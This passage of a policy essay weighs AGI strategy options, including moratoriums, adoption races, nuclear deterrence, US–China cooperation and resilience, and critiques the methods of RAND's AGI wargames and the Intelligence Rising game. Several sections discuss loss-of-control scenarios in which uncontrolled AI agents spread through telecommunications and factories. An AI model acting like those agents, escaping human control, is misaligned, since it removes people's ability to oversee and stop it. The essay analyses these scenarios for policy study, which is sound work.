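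Kreps's argument gives little support to a Manhattan Project, though. It depends on rivals seeing some of each other's progress, for example through published test results and the amount of computing power in use. A secret programme would be fast, but rivals couldn't see its progress. She also admits that openness creates a prisoner's dilemma, since a country that reveals its progress may lose out to one that doesn't.

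### What a moratorium would do to them

A moratorium would stop developers from building AGI until they were certain they could control it. This would be the most direct way to prevent an artificial entity from escaping, if everyone stopped. Nobody knows how long the necessary research would take, so the pause might have to last for decades.

It would also delay models that could teach nonexperts to make more dangerous weapons. But people would still have the current models and might find new ways to misuse them, which reduces the benefit of the delay.

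The main drawback of an American pause is that China could get ahead on wonder weapons if it didn't pause too. This objection is very strong if a few months' lead can be decisive, but weaker if military power depends on adoption, since American forces could use the pause to get better at using the AI they already had. Someone who worries mainly about systemic shifts might therefore accept even a one-sided pause, at least for a while.

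A moratorium's effect on instability would depend on whether each country could tell that the other was observing it. Brundage suggests a way to check compliance with safety rules that could also apply here. Because a chip can do only so many calculations per second and few companies make the most advanced ones, inspectors could record where the chips are and account for how their owners use them, until the amount of unexplained computing power, or "dark compute", was acceptably small.

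He notes that past arms control agreements took years of negotiation and research. Without good checks, a moratorium could make both countries more nervous than an open race would, because each might suspect the other of running a secret programme and have no test results to look at.

### Invention against adoption

How bad these tradeoffs are depends on how much a country would lose by coming second. Scholars disagree about this, and so do players in Two Moonshots. RAND's list includes problems that support each side. Wonder weapons are frightening because a country could gain a decisive advantage just by being first, while systemic shifts reward the country that uses AGI best, even if another country invented it.

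Horowitz, who also helped edit the Perry World House papers, has advocated adoption for years. Like electricity, AI is a general-purpose technology, with uses throughout the economy and the armed forces. In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, he expects this to limit the advantage of being first in most uses. Many countries and companies are investing in AI, which makes it hard for any one of them to keep it to itself. Armed forces may also need to reorganise to use it well.

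In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Horowitz worries that American companies will make the breakthroughs while the US government is slow to adopt them. He blames old bureaucracies, the budgeting system and relations between the president and Congress. China might reach the same capabilities later but adopt them faster. When the interviewer asked what test result would convince him that AI was the next nuclear weapon, Horowitz said this was the wrong way to think about it.

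Fearon illustrates the delay with a swarm of military drones. Even if AGI produced a brilliant design, somebody would still have to build factories, and the armed forces would have to make thousands of decisions about who will fly the drones, what they will replace and how to train people. The people involved want different things and keep information from one another, and a better design doesn't remove those obstacles.

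A hypothetical example shows how adoption could matter more than invention. Suppose the United States builds a new system and needs 60 months to spread it steadily through its forces. China copies the system 12 months later but needs only 24 months to spread it. The table shows when each country gains an advantage, depending on what share of its forces must use the system.

| Share of forces that must use the system | United States gets there | China gets there |
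|---|---|---|
| 10% | Month 6 | Month 14 |
| 25% | Month 15 | Month 18 |
| 50% | Month 30 | Month 24 |
| 100% | Month 60 | Month 36 |

China overtakes the United States in month 20, when each has equipped a third of its forces. If the advantage requires equipping more than a third, China, the faster adopter, gets it first. If it requires only a tenth, the United States, the inventor, has it alone for about eight months.

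Horowitz and people who fear wonder weapons could therefore both be right, but about different capabilities. A few hundred specialists with one data centre might be able to carry out a devastating cyberattack, so a short lead could be enough for that, whereas replacing an air force with drones takes an entire industry.

The example assumes that AGI doesn't speed up adoption. If the first AGI could quickly design better versions of itself and run the factories, the American figure of 60 months would shrink and the Chinese would be copying an outdated system. Much of the dispute is about whether adoption is slowed by thinking, which AGI could do faster, or by persuading people and building things, where it might help much less.

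Other scholars also expect AGI to bring a smaller break with the past. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, accepts that the country developing it would probably gain military advantages, but considers them uncertain and easy to overstate. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, expects AGI to add to the existing security environment and to follow the same path as earlier innovations that do no physical damage themselves.

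Chinese policymakers seem to lean the same way. An essay in War on the Rocks reports that they care far more about spreading AI through the economy soon than about an AGI breakthrough. China is building fewer AI data centres than the United States, and many of them reportedly sit unused. Chinese technologists also have reason not to talk about AGI, since they understand that the Party sees it as a possible source of political instability. The company DeepSeek is an important exception.

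This makes the crash programme in Two Moonshots look less typical of Chinese policy. Beijing could still start one, especially if an American Manhattan Project persuaded it to change its mind.

### What nuclear weapons would still prevent

Fearon has a different reason for doubting that coming second would be a disaster. With nuclear weapons, a country can destroy another's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against an American invasion. AGI would change this only if it let a country destroy all of an opponent's nuclear weapons in a first strike, or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

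He considers both unlikely. To disarm an opponent, an attacker would have to find and hit submarines, bombers and mobile launchers at almost the same time. The plan would have thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could test it in real conditions. For illustration, a plan that required 1,000 independent steps to work, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, would succeed only about 37 per cent of the time. The opponent could lower the odds further by using decoys or moving its weapons at random.

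A near-perfect missile shield wouldn't solve the problem either, because a country could smuggle small nuclear devices into its opponent's cities. Fearon points out that traffickers bring in huge volumes of drugs despite great efforts to stop them.

He concludes from this that wonder weapons and systemic shifts aren't likely enough to justify an intensive arms race or pre-emptive attacks. He would give more attention to nonexperts and, to some extent, to instability. He has no considered view on artificial entities. Nuclear deterrence probably wouldn't help much against an uncontrolled agent, which has no cities to lose.

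This is a persuasive argument that AGI would not let China conquer the United States, but it is less reassuring about smaller losses. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He also says that if only one side could shut down its enemy's military networks and clear intruders from its own, its ordinary forces could become much stronger in the short run. This is close to Mitre's splendid cyber strike. The United States could be safe from invasion and still lose something it was prepared to fight for. Countries without nuclear weapons would also have to rely on an ally's promise to defend them with its own.

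Leaders also might not believe Fearon. Mueller, in his paper for the collection, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers expect AGI to do, regardless of what it can do. A president who wrongly thinks a rival is about to become invulnerable has the same reason to attack as one who is right. But Mueller also notes that China may not want to attack American AI projects. Sabotage would be counterproductive if China planned to let the Americans do the pioneering work, spy on them, and try to make better use of the results.

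### Cooperation with China, problem by problem

RAND researchers Michael Chase and William Marcellino argue that some cooperation would probably help both countries avoid bad outcomes. According to RAND's newsletter, they don't expect it to happen without deliberate, carefully calibrated diplomacy.

The five problems give the two governments different reasons to cooperate. Neither gains from a terrorist's virus, and Fearon compares their position with that of the United States and the Soviet Union, which came to share an interest in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. He warns that biology is much harder to regulate, because scientists need wide access to the same tools and inspectors would struggle to spot forbidden work. Players in Robot Insurgency wanted Beijing's help because neither government gains from an AI agent that nobody controls.

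They have much less reason to cooperate on wonder weapons, since each would like one. An agreement to modernise their armed forces more slowly seems even less likely. On instability, both would benefit from avoiding an unwanted war, but a government that shows its rival what a data centre is for may reveal the secrets inside it.

In the last of the Perry World House papers, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe suggest a way round that difficulty. Civilian and military AI are often so similar that inspectors would need access to a country's economic and military secrets to tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" that makes military systems recognisable, for example by running them on separate hardware. Companies might join to avoid being excluded from valuable markets.

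The cartel would help with military systems that governments are willing to acknowledge. A government with a secret wonder weapon would have a strong reason to hide it on civilian machines, so the cartel would probably reduce ordinary suspicion more than the worst fears.

### The Rideout strategy

Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy, published in April 2026, requires less of Beijing because it relies mainly on making the United States more resilient.

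Speakers on a RAND podcast (2026) compare the transition to AGI to shooting the rapids, with technological progress as the current. The government can steer only a little and can't see far ahead, and reaching the end first is no use if the boat capsizes on the way.

The name comes from nuclear strategy. A country that could survive a nuclear attack and still retaliate didn't have to respond the moment it thought one had begun. In the 1950s many people feared a surprise attack that would destroy a superpower's ability to retaliate. By the late 1960s the arsenals were much better able to survive one, so leaders had more time and options, and crises became less intense. Frelinger, who began his career at RAND as a nuclear analyst, calls time an asset.

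The same reasoning applies to Cyber Surprise, where players felt pressure to strike partly because they feared permanent inferiority. If they had known that American banks, power stations and military networks could withstand whatever LING MAO did next, they could have safely waited for better evidence.

Defence is expensive, however, and Mueller's 2025 paper observes that a country pays for most of it in advance, whether or not an attack comes. An AI industry also has many weak points, including chip factories, power lines, data centres and the researchers themselves, and an attacker can choose an unprotected one. The main alternatives he discusses are threatening retaliation, which costs less but works badly when the victim can't prove who attacked, and rewarding restraint, for example by sharing technology.

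*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) gives a reason to think the money would be well spent even without an attack. Jackson measures success in AI by net benefit, which is the gains minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. By that measure, a country that gains 100 points from AI and loses 40 to accidents does worse than one that gains 80 and loses 10. He therefore considers resilience a competitive advantage as well as a safety measure.

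Frelinger and Mueller's rideout strategy helps most with instability, and it would limit the damage from some wonder weapons. Backup systems would also help after an attack by a terrorist or a rogue agent. But Frelinger and Mueller concentrate on conflict between states, and their strategy doesn't address Brundage's concern that developers in a hurry will cut corners.

It also assumes that most of the danger lies in the transition to AGI. If Tegmark is right that nobody could control an AGI, a country that avoided war throughout the transition would face its worst problem once the AGI arrived. Frelinger and Mueller's best reply is that governments have only a limited ability to influence how fast the technology advances, so they should prepare for what it brings. Supporters of a moratorium disagree that governments' influence is so limited.

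## How far the exercises support RAND's findings

Smith and colleagues attribute almost everything in their Robot Insurgency report to "participants". Only 17 of the 50 participants worked or had worked in government, and 11 of those 17 took part in the same run. Because the participants were playing the president's cabinet, a reader could easily mistake their doubts about American readiness for the view of US officials.

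| Run | Players | Current or former government | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 2 | 14% |
| 2 | 13 | 3 | 23% |
| 3 | 12 | 1 | 8% |
| 4 | 11 | 11 | 100% |
| **All four** | **50** | **17** | **34%** |

In the first three runs, six of the 39 players (15 per cent) were officials. Run 3 had one official, two senior analysts and nine junior analysts, so most of the "cabinet" were early-career researchers.

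This affects how strongly the exercises support each finding. If a point came up in all four runs, as the uncertainty about who carried out the attack did, somebody in a room full of officials must have raised it. A point from only one or two runs may have come entirely from analysts. "Many" players thought current capabilities would not be enough, but Smith and colleagues don't say which players. Seventeen people out of 50 could reasonably count as "many", and they might include every official or none.

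Run 4 may not be a fully independent check either. Smith and colleagues adjusted the scenario and the courses of action based on what they learned from earlier groups. If they numbered the runs in the order they held them, the officials played a version that three groups made up mostly of analysts had helped shape.

### Who gets an invitation

RAND's team first invited officials whose current or most recent office dealt heavily with AI policy, then officials from national security agencies whose work AGI might affect. It also invited people recommended by earlier invitees and by RAND's own AI policy experts. It included some officials because they had taken an interest in AI, even though their latest job did not involve it. The team chose analysts who already knew about AI and what it might mean for national security.

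This is a sensible way to find well-informed players, but it probably leaves out officials who consider AGI a fad. A real Principals Committee would consist of whoever held the jobs at the time, and some of them might know very little about AI or refuse to believe that software had taken over a factory.

The players were also in a poor position to say which government plans exist. Former officials may not have heard of plans that agencies made after they left. Serving officials might know of a secret plan but could hardly describe it to outside analysts or a RAND notetaker, so a mistaken claim that the government has no plan may have gone uncorrected.

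Other reports give less detail about participants. Shenk and colleagues count officials, analysts and subject-matter experts together in their total of 119 for Viral Uplift. RAND's report on the economic games lists former officials alongside business leaders, civil-society leaders and researchers. The three European exercises by Shamir and colleagues are the clearest case of officials playing the roles of officials. They involved a total of 45 to 60 senior policymakers, about three times as many government participants as the four Robot Insurgency runs had.

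### What RAND put in front of the players

Two of the main findings from Robot Insurgency concern problems that RAND had raised with the players. In turn 1, RAND asked them how to respond while they were unsure whom to blame, and told them that the government was considering shutting down digital systems. Players then spent much of their time on attribution and shutdowns. Those may well have been the right priorities, but the runs cannot show that players would have put them first without prompting.

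Players raised some points that do not appear in the published outline of the scenario. These are better evidence of the players' own thinking, because apparently nobody had asked about them. One group worried that the agents had already got into the world's telecommunications, and players in two other groups argued about whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines.

The two-hour sessions are also very short. Each has to include two briefings, the players' questions and a closing review, so 12 or 13 people sharing the time equally would each have less than ten minutes to speak. A group can notice in that time that it lacks something, but it can't call an agency to ask whether the thing exists or work out what it would cost.

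Notetakers then listened for the issues players were struggling with and the capabilities and playbooks they seemed to need. Smith and colleagues do not mention any instruction to also record existing arrangements that players considered good enough. If a player said the federal disaster agency could manage the power cuts, and everyone agreed and moved on, that remark would help a government decide where to spend money, but it would have no obvious place in a list of what is missing.

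The method has also changed since the first reports. For the Robot Insurgency report, analysts who had watched the sessions reviewed the notes. For the 26 economic games, notetakers filled in a standard template, an internal RAND AI tool combined the results, and RAND then reviewed them for accuracy and completeness. A reviewer can check accuracy fairly easily by looking up whether players said something. Completeness is harder to check, because a reviewer would have to reread the notes from 52 hours of discussion to find an argument the tool had dropped.

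### Would any crisis produce a missing plan?

People who are unprepared for an emergency and have to advise the president within an hour of learning about it will probably wish that somebody had planned for it. If they would wish this in any emergency, their wish is weak evidence about AGI.

Other crisis exercises reached conclusions much like RAND's without involving AGI, which gives some reason for suspicion. The U.S. Naval War College's *Navy Private Sector Critical Infrastructure War Game Report* (2017) advises companies to work with all levels of government on crisis action plans for major cyberattacks. In October 2018 former senior officials and business leaders played through a campaign of economic cyberattacks, and the organisers stated their conclusion in the title of their memo, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *U.S. Government and Private Industry Must Prepare for Cyber-Enabled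 Economic Warfare Escalations* (2019). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Examining Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity and Resilience* recommends improving the country's capacity to respond to cyber incidents.

One possible explanation is that the United States was badly prepared for large cyberattacks in 2017 and may still be. Another is that crisis exercises lead people to ask for preparation whatever the crisis, partly because organisers usually hold them to encourage it. These examples are not enough to distinguish between the explanations, because they all concern cyberattacks, where the lack of preparation could easily be real.

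Much depends on the players, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an even chance that the government lacks a usable shutdown plan. If it lacks one, players will report the gap in 95 out of 100 sessions. If it has one, players who know little about government planning might still report a gap in 80 sessions, because they have never heard of the plan. Players who know the government's plans well might make that mistake in only 20.

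| Evidence | Chance that the plan is really missing |
|---|---|
| Before any session | 50% |
| One session of poorly informed players reports a gap | 54% |
| Four sessions of poorly informed players report a gap | 67% |
| One session of well-informed players reports a gap | 83% |

One session with the right people is better evidence than four with the wrong ones. The 67 per cent figure is also generous, because it is calculated as if the four sessions were independent. If all of them used the same scenario, courses of action and notetaking instructions, a flaw in the design would affect all four.

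A comparison group would help a great deal. RAND could run the same two-hour exercise, with the same kind of players and the same notetakers, on a major hurricane, for which the government has plans and long experience. If the players still reported that nobody had thought the problem through, the format would be producing much of the result. If they called the plans adequate and talked about carrying them out, the complaints about AI would look far more serious.

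The objection also matters less for specific findings. Almost any group might say that the country needs a plan, but asking for a built-in off switch takes some thought about robots in particular. An engineer can judge that idea without trusting the exercise, and an official who wants to know whether the government has an inventory of internet-connected robots can ask the departments that would keep one. Much of what players reported can be checked in this way, which would cost much less than another round of games.

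### RAND's reply

RAND responds to much of this by saying that it wants to find questions and gaps, and doesn't claim to predict what will happen. Smith and colleagues call their report an "initial view" and say that its list of capabilities is not exhaustive. A mixed group is an advantage for finding questions. If a 25-year-old analyst thinks of a problem that 16 former officials missed, her lack of government experience doesn't matter, because somebody can look into the problem afterwards. Small changes between runs are also reasonable if the aim is to get better questions out of each group, though a statistician would object to them.

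The reply works well as long as RAND claims no more than that, but RAND sometimes does claim more. Girven describes the runs as a growing body of evidence about how people reason under deep uncertainty, including how the quality of their decisions changes as technology speeds up. To measure that change, RAND would need a standard for a good decision and a comparison of similar players facing faster and slower versions of the same crisis, and notes on what players felt they lacked provide neither.

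It has also become less clear whether the proposals are the players' views or RAND's own advice. The 2025 reports presented capabilities and playbooks as things that players wanted. The 2026 report on the economic games lists recommendations for policymakers, such as authorising emergency spending in advance, although RAND also describes its findings as what participants believed necessary. A reader in Congress might reasonably assume that RAND had tested these recommendations.

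RAND's planned reruns, which would supply some of the missing capabilities, such as quick attribution, would go some way towards a test. Work on gaming methods helps to explain why this would be a different kind of evidence. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describe four types of policy game that Bartels distinguished in a 2020 dissertation at RAND's own graduate school:

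- **System exploration** draws out experts' ideas of how a problem works and how it might develop.
- **Alternative conditions** compares what players decide when something about their situation changes.
- **Innovation** looks for options that depart from current practice.
- **Evaluation** judges players' actions against a standard.

The runs so far are mainly system exploration games, with some innovation when players invent new tools. The reruns would be an alternative conditions game, comparing groups that have a capability with groups that lack it.

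The comparison would work only if the two groups of players were similar. In the four Robot Insurgency runs, the share of players from government ranged from 8 to 100 per cent. If a group of officials with quick attribution did better than a group of junior analysts without it, the cause could be either the attribution or the officials' experience. RAND could recruit one large pool of players and assign them to the two versions at random, but that would be difficult to arrange with busy people.

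More runs of the same kind would not solve the problem, and the published totals may overstate how much evidence there is. RAND's reports on Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency, Viral Uplift, Cyber Surprise, Societal Warfare, the economic games, loss of control and Europe list 102 runs in total. But the report on loss of control may share games with several of the others, and the scenarios and dates are consistent with anywhere from about 60 to 102 separate games. When two of these reports agree, they may be describing the same game.

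### Games with live opponents

The fixed script is a separate weakness, because players' advice doesn't change what happens in the second turn. Under Gruetzemacher and colleagues' definitions, this makes the format closer to a "decision game" than to a full tabletop exercise. A decision game takes an hour or two, and players' choices usually don't affect what happens next. Gruetzemacher's group considers such games good for collecting data and for deciding which scenarios deserve longer, more detailed treatment.

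RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes another game, in which national leaders develop AGI and bring it into their societies while facing economic, military and cultural difficulties. The game is about how countries might behave towards one another during that period, which the Day After exercises can only assume. Tsunami is therefore a better tool for studying whether an American race to AGI would provoke China, but a worse one for studying what the US government would need at the start of a crisis.

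The game with the longest published record comes from outside RAND. Gruetzemacher and two colleagues run Intelligence Rising, in which teams usually play two governments and two technology companies, such as the United States, China, Google and Baidu. Each turn works as follows:

1. Every team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and decides where to spend its AI research effort. It can keep either choice secret.
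2. All teams commit themselves before they know what the others have done.
3. The facilitator decides what happens, taking into account each team's budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber power, and sometimes rolling a die.
4. Teams advance along a prepared tree of AI technologies, which ends in "radically transformative AI", a technology that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

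The facilitators looked back on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which lasted almost 200 hours in total. The companies usually raced each other, and they stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Teams then tended to form national blocs, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI. Theft of AI models and research secrets was among the most common events in the games. Agreements to slow down were hard to reach, and deception was common even after teams reached them.

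This supports the worry of some Two Moonshots players that helping American AI development could destabilise relations with China. The Day After exercises can't provide this kind of support, because in Intelligence Rising a player on the other side chose to attack and had reasons for it. But most of the people playing China were not Chinese. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in the United Kingdom and seven in the United States, and the only in-person game in Asia was in Singapore. The facilitators noticed that players were much more comfortable playing Western governments and companies than Chinese ones. Even Americans found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

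### What the Intelligence Rising team says against its own evidence

Gruetzemacher and colleagues are unusually open about their study's weaknesses. The three facilitators designed and ran the game, supplied the observations and wrote the paper, and they are similar in age, gender and academic background. They also traded lessons between games, so their impressions are not independent. They filled in their record form for only 17 of the 43 games and wrote client reports for about a quarter, so much of the account relies on memory.

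The players were mostly young, well educated and well off. Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be very concerned about AI risk. The other groups came mainly from universities, training courses, think tanks and companies, and the paper does not list government as a category of client. RAND's exercises are clearly stronger on this point, even though officials made up only a third of the Robot Insurgency players.

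The facilitators also wanted the game to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. They made AI progress in the game faster than they expected so that players would consider that they might be surprised. The faster pace turned out to be more accurate than their own expectations. They report that playing could greatly change people's beliefs and made the idea of transformative AI seem normal, but they describe this as an impression and planned a separate study with surveys and interviews.

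RAND's players may have had a similar experience, as players in its 1990s cyber exercises did, so the session itself may have caused some of their alarm at the end. RAND could measure this effect cheaply by asking every player the same few questions before the briefing, after turn 2 and again some months later.

### What European officials add

RAND's report on 17 games that were held in Europe or used European scenarios examines what Europe would need to cope with harmful effects of AI. These games could include Americans playing through a European crisis or Europeans playing through an American one. They don't necessarily show what Europeans think about Europe, so they are hard to use as a separate test.

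The exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France are a better comparison. Shamir and colleagues based them on the 2026 International AI Safety Report and developed them with Mila, a research institute in Quebec, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Criminals using an AI model are also much easier to imagine than a robot insurgency.

Some of the findings are specific enough to be useful even if one doubts the exercise format. Officials could not decide which systems to protect first, because their national agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed critical infrastructure was to AI-enabled attacks. Players in Robot Insurgency had the same difficulty and fell back on a list of broad sectors. Officials also found it more useful to give practical information to the people most at risk than to issue general warnings or say nothing. In Robot Insurgency,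 where the argument over what to tell the public was left unsettled, a government could send instructions to the operators of one model of robot instead of warning the whole country about robots.

They disagreed about foreign help in a way American players would recognize. Some information about the attacks could have helped other countries defend themselves, but officials had to choose between sharing it with a few trusted allies and sharing it widely, including with possible adversaries. They also saw the crisis as an opportunity, since it brought money, attention and political will that governments rarely give to preparation in quiet times. This casts some doubt on the hope that exercises will persuade governments to prepare beforehand.

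### Findings that recur

The table compares RAND's games centred on the United States with the three European exercises and Intelligence Rising.

| Finding | RAND's US games | European exercises | Intelligence Rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Governments need their own means of judging AI models** | Players wanted this in Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency and the economic games | Officials had to rely on the developer's account | Facilitators concluded that governments need technical advice independent of company lobbying |
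| **International cooperation is hard to arrange in time** | All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted it; players asked for plans and a back channel in advance | Negotiations were too slow for the crisis | Agreements usually needed strong intervention by governments, and trust was scarce |
| **Governments act late** | Players lacked plans | Officials lacked agreed thresholds | Policy was slow and mostly reactive |
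| **Officials do not know which infrastructure is most exposed** | Robot Insurgency | Agencies had no baseline assessment | Not among the recurring themes |
| **AI companies could become too powerful for governments** | A repeated worry in the economic games | Acting against a state-backed developer was politically costly | Players often resisted the idea that one company could take control of the future |

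The need for independent assessment of AI models is the best-supported finding. It came up among American analysts and officials, among serving officials in three European countries, and in a game with different rules and a different kind of player. It also has an obvious cause outside the games, because private companies build the most advanced models and know more about them than anyone else does.

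The finding that cooperation is difficult has nearly as much support. RAND's players tended to see the problem as a lack of preparation, which a back channel or a ready-made diplomatic plan would ease. Teams in Intelligence Rising had several turns to make agreements and still deceived one another. A channel to Beijing may be necessary, but those games give no reason to expect it to be enough.

The finding that governments act late is weaker than it looks, because all three kinds of exercise force governments to catch up. RAND's format starts with the crisis already under way, and the European exercises used the same method. In Intelligence Rising, each team has only two policy actions a turn, while the technology advances quickly by design.

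The last row of the table shows a real disagreement. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspect that their players found a single dominant company hard to imagine because it was so unlike anything they knew, but accept that the players may have been right about how markets work. Those games ended in July 2024, while RAND's economic games ran from April 2025 to May 2026, by which time a handful of AI companies had become much richer and more prominent. Players' fears in the later games may reflect the news as much as the scenario. The fears could still be reasonable, but they might change again in two years.

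### Who pays for the exercises

Several donors to RAND's AGI centre, including Open Philanthropy, Longview and Jaan Tallinn, are known for funding work on the dangers of advanced AI. Smith and colleagues also list DALHAP Investments, Ergo Impact and a Swedish foundation, Charlottes och Fredriks Stiftelse. RAND's later report on loss of control lists most of the same donors, but omits Tallinn and uses Open Philanthropy's new name, Coefficient Giving. It also repeats RAND's statement that donors have no influence over its findings or recommendations.

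Donors could still affect the results without changing any findings, because money helps determine which questions researchers study. Smith and colleagues emphasised loss of control in Robot Insurgency because of the size of the possible harm, which is a defensible reason. But many of these donors also worry most about loss of control, and a centre funded by shipping companies might have written more scenarios about ports. A promise not to influence findings does not cover the choice of questions, and it would be hard to write one that did.

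Some of the evidence counts against strong donor influence. Players in Predd and colleagues' Two Moonshots runs often recommended capital investment and looser energy rules to speed up American AI companies. RAND published these recommendations even though a donor worried about reckless AI development would be unlikely to welcome them. RAND funded the economic games separately, from its own resources, including operating income, its long-term investment fund and gifts that donors had not tied to a particular purpose. Players in those games still called for independent evaluation of AI models, so that finding does not depend on the donors who support the work on loss of control.

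Intelligence Rising is less useful as a check on this point because its backers are similar to RAND's. Its early funding came from the Long-Term Future Fund, which also supports work on AI risk. RAND also has its own interest in the findings, because it sells research and planning advice and tends to conclude from its exercises that the government needs more research and planning.

The simplest remedy is for other people to run the games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they would welcome role-playing exercises by other teams and in other parts of the world, so that researchers could compare the lessons. RAND's format is short and simple enough for others to use. A university in India or an association of electricity companies could play Robot Insurgency with its own facilitator and with notetakers told to record what players thought would work as well as what they thought was missing.
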